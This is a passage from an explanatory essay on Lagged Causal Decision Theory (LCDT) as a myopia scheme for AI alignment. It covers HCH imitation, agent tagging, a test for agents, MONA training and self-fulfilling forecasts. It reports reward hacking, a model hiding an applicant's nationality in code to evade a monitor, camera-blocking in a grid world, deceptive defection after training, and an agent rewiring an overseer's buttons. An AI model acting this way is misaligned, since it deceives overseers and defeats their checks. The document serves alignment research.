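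Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not affect its utility through the environment. This assumption holds for Imitation, where LCDT deletes nothing, so a good enough LCDT imitator must learn the causes of the behaviour it imitates. The assumption fails in the noisy kite example and the matching game, because the agent's act affects its utility through the kite or the other player. The theorem therefore does not apply to the arrows LCDT deletes in those cases.

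*General agents contain world models* (2025) covers agents whose actions do change the environment. It assumes that the agent observes the environment's full state and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. It proves that if an agent has low enough regret across a diverse set of goals, its policy contains an accurate predictive model of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment, and shows that less general agents also contain such a model.

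An LCDT agent does not meet this condition if some of the goals can be reached only through other people. The delivery robot, for example, stays silent at the door and has a regret of 8 − 2 = 6. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the agent's policy contains a model of how people respond to it. The agent may have such a model but use it only for learning, so observers might not be able to recover it from the agent's choices. If they varied the price of the kite ticket, they would find that the agent buys at any price below 0.72, the cut model's prediction.

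The theorems therefore don't prove that an agent with two models must use the more accurate one to choose. But they imply that if an agent has low regret on a broad enough range of goals, including goals it can reach only by influencing people, its policy reflects that influence. Such an agent can't be using LCDT as intended, even if its designers believe the cut is still in place, so training a system to pursue such goals well would work against the cut.

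## Imitation, and which parts of the world count as agents

An LCDT agent makes its worst choices when its payoff depends on how somebody responds to it. Its proposers therefore recommend using it to give the answers that HCH would give, a task in which nobody's response affects the payoff. For this, the agent needs a model of HCH, and a model of people good enough to answer for them may itself contain agents.

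### Imitating HCH

As in the simple Imitation problem, the imitator's utility depends only on how closely its output matches HCH's, and no arrow runs from the output to HCH. The cut model and the full model are therefore the same in every respect that matters to the agent's choice of output.

In the discussion of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Collman objected that LCDT agents would accept terrible side effects on other agents for a small gain elsewhere. Hubinger replied that an agent imitating HCH has no such gain to pursue, because matching HCH is the only utility it can influence without going through another agent. It would not delete itself to free up disk space, because HCH wouldn't. Hubinger claimed that an LCDT agent imitating a reasonably accurate model of HCH would end up aligned, and said he knew of no other decision theory for which this was true.

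CDT is less safe here because an imitator that answers many questions can influence what people ask next. Suppose it has a 0.8 chance of matching HCH on each of eleven questions. It could instead give a provocative first answer, which is certain not to match but leads people to ask ten easy questions that it is certain to match. Answering honestly gives an expected 11 × 0.8 = 8.8 matches and provoking people gives 10, so a CDT imitator provokes them. An LCDT imitator ignores its influence on their questions and tries to match HCH's first answer.

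A commenter pointed out that HCH thinks about the long term, so anything that imitates it must do so too. Shimi agreed, but said that the simulator considers distant consequences only to work out what HCH would do next, and that its output is deceptive only if HCH's would be. Hubinger thought HCH was a suitable target, while Shimi was less convinced that it would never deceive. Holtman worried that small errors in the model of a human would grow as simulated humans consulted one another. If each level passes on a correct answer 95% of the time, for example, an answer that depends on ten levels is correct only about 60% of the time. Collman hoped that a model that accounts for its own inaccuracy would become less certain at each level instead of confidently wrong.

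Hubinger also claims that such an agent defects in deployment if and only if it defects in training. LCDT removes one reason for a difference, because the agent ignores how its overseers will respond to what they see, but there can be others. An imitator may answer a question badly in deployment, without any intent to deceive, because it never met that kind of question in training. Another commenter imagined a hostile agent that runs 1,000 copies of the LCDT agent and rewards them for some harmful act. If a simple program delivers the reward, there is no agent between the act and the reward, so LCDT doesn't cut the connection. An LCDT agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any of the copies assigns a probability of 1,000/1,001 to being a copy. If it expects such copies only in situations that look like deployment, it could behave well throughout training and badly afterwards.

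Collman accepted that LCDT would prevent the agent itself from being deceptive, but thought it mostly moved the problem into the simulation. Developers would still have to find a harmless simulation, and he did not see why that would be easier than finding a harmless agent.

### When the simulation is itself an agent

The imitator has to decide how to work out HCH's answer as well as what answer to give. It might, for instance, correct an error in its simulation or give part of it more computing time. Collman's main difficulty concerns these choices. If a simulation matches a person's output for every input in some range, and the person behaves as an agent over that range, the simulation seems to behave as an agent too. An LCDT agent then has to assume that no adjustment can affect what the simulation does.

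Suppose the imitator's simulated Hugh gives HCH's answer with probability 0.6. Correcting him would raise this to 0.9 but reduce utility by 0.05, and a match is worth 1. Under the full model, correcting him has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, and leaving him alone has 0.6. If the simulated Hugh is tagged as an agent, LCDT deletes the arrow from the correction to his answers. If the imitator's prior gives each of its two actions probability 0.5, it then expects a match with probability 0.75 whichever it chooses. It values the correction at 0.70 and leaving him alone at 0.75, so it leaves the error in place. For the same reason, it would erase half of his memories if this saved a little electricity that it cared about.

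Collman added that the impossible combinations could return here. An adjustment might make an event 99% likely through a path with no agents in it, while the part of the model behind an agent tag still used a probability of 50% for that event. The imitation graph is therefore coherent for the choice of an answer, but it doesn't cover the agent's choices while computing that answer.

Hubinger called this a real concern with LCDT. He replied that the difficulty is in running agents internally, not in having the goal of imitating one, so an LCDT agent would try to simulate HCH using only non-agentic means. He thought this might be an advantage, because a simulation with no agents inside it seems much safer, but he conceded there might be no efficient way to do it. An LCDT agent would also have to divide its own decision into separate computations and know which to label as agents. Hubinger regarded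 this as a problem for every decision theory based on CDT.

Collman was not satisfied. Developers could build the simulation from parts that are not agents individually, but a human also consists of such parts, and LCDT is supposed to protect humans. One possible answer is that the imitator needs only some of a person's responses, and a system that reproduces those might not count as an agent even though the person does. Even so, the imitator might create an agent by accident, when an adjustment that usually improves a useful calculation happens to turn it into an agent. LCDT would then reason badly about the result.

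He tentatively suggested ranking LCDT agents. An agent of rank n would ignore its influence on every agent except LCDT agents of a higher rank. (The rejected variant LCDT[N] instead lets influence pass through N decisions of any kind.) An imitator of rank 1 could then create a helper of rank 2 and adjust it sensibly, while the helper would ignore its own influence on the imitator. Collman thought the idea would probably not work. It doesn't help with the simulated Hugh, who is not an LCDT agent, or with agents created by accident. Collman saw a basic conflict between making an agent indifferent to its influence on other agents and making it reliably avoid creating them.

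### How the level of description decides what LCDT cuts

LCDT's proposers say that all its guarantees disappear if the model doesn't mark which nodes are agents' decisions. Their example is a model that describes a human as a mechanism in which no single component is an agent.

The delivery robot shows the effect. We can represent the resident by one tagged node, or by a chain of untagged nodes for her ears, neurons and muscles. She responds to the bell in the same way under both descriptions. With an even forecast, the LCDT robot calculates:

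| Description of the resident | Utility of ringing | Utility of silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tagged node | 4.5 | 5.5 | Stays silent |
| Untagged neurons | 8 | 2 | Rings |

The robot becomes more useful when nobody tags the neurons, but it also regains the incentive to deceive. In ten rounds of Iterated Imitation, an agent that misses every early round makes the final human copy it. If the model describes that human as untagged neurons, missing the first round lowers the agent's reward by 1 but can raise its expected reward in the last round from 10 to 20. The agent still can't influence its own later decisions, so it misses the first round on purpose only if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that its later selves will miss all the other early rounds.

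One commenter imagined an agent that is sure it can't influence people but has found inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" that produce the results it wants. Shimi replied that the agent should recognise when its model splits another agent into parts, and should still treat the whole as beyond its influence. But he expected a competitive imitator to model a human in some detail instead of as a single distribution, and he thought the detail would make it easier for overseers to understand. Collman pointed out that the agent might just be a wrapper around an opaque program that computes HCH's answers. An agent that divides a person more finely has more nodes to recognise as parts of that person.

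Designers could have LCDT cut the arrow into anything that is part of an agent at any level of description. However, an agent that describes fewer things as agents can influence more of the world, so training that rewards results would favour models that leave agents out. Shimi and Hubinger hope that capable systems will learn the concept of an agent anyway, because large language models have to reproduce many texts that rely on it. They also suggest training the agent to copy how people apply the concept. People tend to see agency in too many things, so most errors would be cautious ones. Those errors could still stop the agent from doing simple tasks. For example, a robot that treats lifts as agents will not press the call button.

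The level of description also matters in Collman's two-button example, in which the agent leaves the human's choice alone but swaps what the buttons do. Suppose the agent gets 1 if its project goes ahead, and its overseer presses "go" with probability 0.1 and "stop" with probability 0.9. If the overseer's press and the wiring are separate nodes, swapping the wires raises the agent's expected utility from 0.1 to 0.9, and there is no arrow for LCDT to delete. If a single tagged node represents the order the overseer gives, LCDT deletes the arrow from the wiring to that node, and the agent gains nothing by swapping the wires.

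Collman concluded that the agent would have to ignore its influence on other agents' decisions and on the effects of those decisions. But this rule would make imitation impossible if it applied to everything downstream of an agent. The imitator's score depends on HCH's answer, so the score is downstream of HCH, and the imitator would have to assume that its output did not affect the score.

Holtman raised the opposite problem, that many models use a single node for a large part of the environment, including its people, vases and conveyor belts. If that node is tagged as an agent, the LCDT agent believes it can't move the conveyor belt, but if the node is untagged, the LCDT agent is free to manipulate the people. Splitting the node solves this when the model allows it. Holtman thought that even imperfect tags would suppress some kinds of manipulation, so LCDT could be useful with a fairly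 opaque learned model.

### A test for agents

The tags would be less arbitrary if an experiment could show where they belong. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes such an experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm, for example, would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

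Their main example is a mouse on icy ground that chooses to go left or right. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If we swap the two cheese probabilities and give the mouse time to learn this, it will start going left.

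Kenton and colleagues represent this kind of change by pairing every ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which determines the rule that the ordinary variable follows. For the mouse, the mechanism variables are its decision rule, the probability of slipping and the location of the cheese. The agent can learn about a change to a mechanism and adapt to it. Changing an ordinary variable affects only one trial, after the decision rule is in place.

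The procedure has four steps:

1. Take each pair of variables, including mechanism variables. Hold all the others fixed and vary the first. If the second one's distribution changes, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
2. Examine each arrow from one mechanism to another. Call the arrow terminal if the second mechanism still responds to the first after we stop the first variable from affecting anything else, but no longer responds once the second variable affects nothing.
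3. Mark a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

The arrow from the cheese's location to the mouse's decision rule is terminal, but the arrow from the ice's slipperiness is not, because the mouse would stop caring about the ice if its own position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. The test therefore identifies one decision, the mouse's choice of direction, and one utility, getting the cheese.

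We could tell the resident at the robot's door that parcels will now arrive through the window. If she then stops answering the bell, her behaviour depends on what opening the door achieves, so her decision gets a tag. An automatic door would keep opening, so it gets no tag and the LCDT robot can use it.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

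- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and includes at least one of each.
- Every agent chooses the best response in every situation, whatever changes the experimenters make to the mechanisms.
- Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch between equally good rules without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter.
- Experimenters can make any variable follow any deterministic rule, and the agents can find out about it.

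The first assumption fails if an agent's choice affects only someone else's utility. A customer tipping a waiter after a meal is roughly in this position, because the tip can't improve a meal already eaten, although a known habit of rewarding good service may have improved it. In a case with the same structure, the procedure classifies the decision of the agent in the customer's role as an ordinary chance event. An LCDT waiter using that classification would be free to deceive customers for larger tips.

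The procedure also makes a mistake when a human and a robot have the same utility, because it assigns all their decisions to one agent. This mistake wouldn't affect LCDT, which treats its own later decisions and other agents' decisions the same way.

Some of the test's correct results would also cause trouble for LCDT. An existing thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it doesn't adapt if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, although the thermostat together with the process of designing it is an agent. A reinforcement learning system is generally an agent during training, but its policy usually stops being one when training ends and it no longer changes. An LCDT agent relying on this test wouldn't tag such systems as agents, so the tags wouldn't stop it from manipulating them. If its own later behaviour followed such a fixed policy, it could also make long plans through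 its later selves.

The test appears to support Collman about simulations. If we tell an accurate simulation of Hugh that his answers will have different consequences, it will change the answers as Hugh would. This depends on what the simulation does, not how it works inside, so simulating Hugh by "non-agentic means" would not remove the tag unless the simulation left out this kind of response.

Kenton and colleagues say that the labels their test assigns depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, the test labels those effects as decisions. They also warn that the level of detail may determine whether the test finds an agent. So the test can't be used to choose between the two descriptions of the resident, though it can check for decisions in either one.

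A graph may also omit an influence on people that appears when the mechanisms are included. For example, *Agent Incentives* describes a recommender system that is rewarded for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers build the predictor from records of how users reacted to past recommendations, the system still adapts to how it influences people. A system trained to imitate people has the same problem if those people have been reading its earlier answers. LCDT would remove the motive to influence people from each choice, but training could still favour answers that make people more predictable.

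The test could probably supply tags for a small simulated environment, where experiments are easy to run. In the real world, it would require changing the consequences of people's actions, waiting for them to notice, and repeating this for every variable in the model. An LCDT agent might instead run the experiments in its full model, by asking how each part of the world would behave if its actions had different effects. The accuracy of the tags would then depend on the accuracy of the model, and whoever trained the agent would have to make sure it ran the test honestly.

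Shimi and Hubinger thought that finite factored sets, a framework developed by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, might help with inferring the features that LCDT needs. The framework is a way to infer which variables come before others from the ways a set of possible worlds can be divided into independent factors, so it doesn't need to start with a causal graph. Hubinger also hoped it would show how to split decisions into smaller computations, but they had not looked into it in detail. Kenton and colleagues note that their definition of agents closely matches Garrabrant's view of agents as ways for the future to influence the past, but they kept to causal graphs. Hubinger's next proposal used a different idea.

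### Myopic training after LCDT

*A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (Hubinger, November 2021) describes a plan for training advanced AI. Developers would first describe a simple class of agents that never have a reason to deceive and can do everything the developers want from an AI. They would then find a way to check whether a system belongs to this class. They would guide the system into the class early in training, before it is capable of deception, and keep it there. Ordinary testing could find the remaining faults, since the system would not be hiding them.

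LCDT was evidence that the first step was possible. Hubinger said it had reduced the problem of specifying myopia to that of specifying agency. But he did not expect the final solution to look much like LCDT, because he thought that training favours systems with short descriptions, and a definition of "agent" makes the description longer. He preferred an agent whose goal concerns only its own output, not the output's effects on the world. For example, its goal could be to produce the output closest to HCH's. This still requires a stable boundary between the agent and the world, and Hubinger said that boundary should exclude other agents, as LCDT does.

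Most replies were about whether such an agent could be both useful and safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a plan with carefully chosen distant effects must come from reasoning about those effects, whatever we call the system that produces it. Another participant, dxu, applied this to HCH, arguing that an imitation good enough to be useful would also copy whatever dangerous reasoning HCH does. Hubinger answered that developers should have the agent imitate something that doesn't deceive, and that they can't run HCH itself because it is too inefficient. He agreed that HCH was probably not capable enough, and suggested more powerful objectives that a myopic system could still pursue safely.

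Yudkowsky also expected imperfect copies of a person to become lethal when scaled up to do vast amounts of work. Richard Ngo asked why a system trained to imitate HCH would not acquire HCH's long-term goals. Hubinger accepted that training on imitation alone would probably produce the wrong goal, which is why his plan had further steps. Collman repeated his concern about agents inside the simulation. He thought LCDT removed the incentives it was meant to remove, but expected it to be too broken to do anything useful.

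Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, approached the problem through training, which requires no agent tags or cut model. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result, plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only ones made of steps the overseer expects to be useful.

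They tested MONA in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers repeated each kind of training ten times.
- A language model reviewed loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for references to the applicant's nationality, which helped to predict how the loan would perform. Ordinary training led it to record the nationality in a hidden code.
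- An agent in a small grid world was supposed to push one block into a hole in front of a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and then score twice.

MONA prevented these strategies in all three settings. However, the strategies could appear despite the short-sighted training when the approval depended on real outcomes. The language models were versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and their tasks had only two steps.

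Like LCDT, MONA removes the agent's incentive to influence its own later rewards. When it acts, a MONA agent provably has an incentive to control the present state and rewards, but not any later ones. The present rewards include the overseer's approval, so the agent still has a reason to make the overseer think well of its action. In return, the agent can deal with people. A MONA-trained robot would ring the doorbell if its overseer expected this to help, and would rewire the buttons for later gain only if the overseer approved. MONA can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as flattering a user, and it may stop an agent from finding good strategies that no human would have thought of.

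Others have considered using LCDT to make predictions safer, since publishing a prediction can make it come true. Suppose a system scores 1 for correctly predicting whether there will be a run on a bank, and 0 otherwise. Depositors withdraw their money with probability 0.95 if it predicts a run and 0.2 if it doesn't. A CDT system's expected score is 0.95 if it predicts a run and 0.8 if it predicts none, so it predicts the run and helps to cause it.

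Arun says in the April 2026 post *Recursive forecasting* that *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists, among possible remedies, LCDT models that would ignore the direct influence of their predictions on other agents. The proposal keeps the cut but applies it to a system's predictions. In the bank example, an LCDT system predicts a run if it gives more than a 40% probability to making that prediction, and otherwise predicts no run. LCDT removes the system's incentive to cause the more predictable outcome, but a system that is certain it will predict a run still does so, and is right 95% of the time.

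Arun's own proposal starts from a myopic system, one that cares only about rewards it will receive soon. Such a system has no reason to try hard on a question about an election three months away. Developers could instead ask it in August to predict its September answer, in September to predict its October answer, and in October to predict the election result. They would reward each answer for matching the next one, and the October answer for matching the actual result. If the system could foresee a mistake in its September answer, it would have a reason in September to avoid that mistake, so its best strategy in August is to predict the actual result.

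This method depends on developers keeping control of the rewards until the election, and on the predictions not affecting the result. LCDT comes up only as a possible answer to self-fulfilling predictions, not as a way to make the system myopic, and Arun says LCDT models have problems of their own and would need some modification. They would at least suit the intermediate steps, where the system imitates its own next answer. If its August answer could influence the September one, an LCDT system would have no incentive to use that influence to make the August answer correct.
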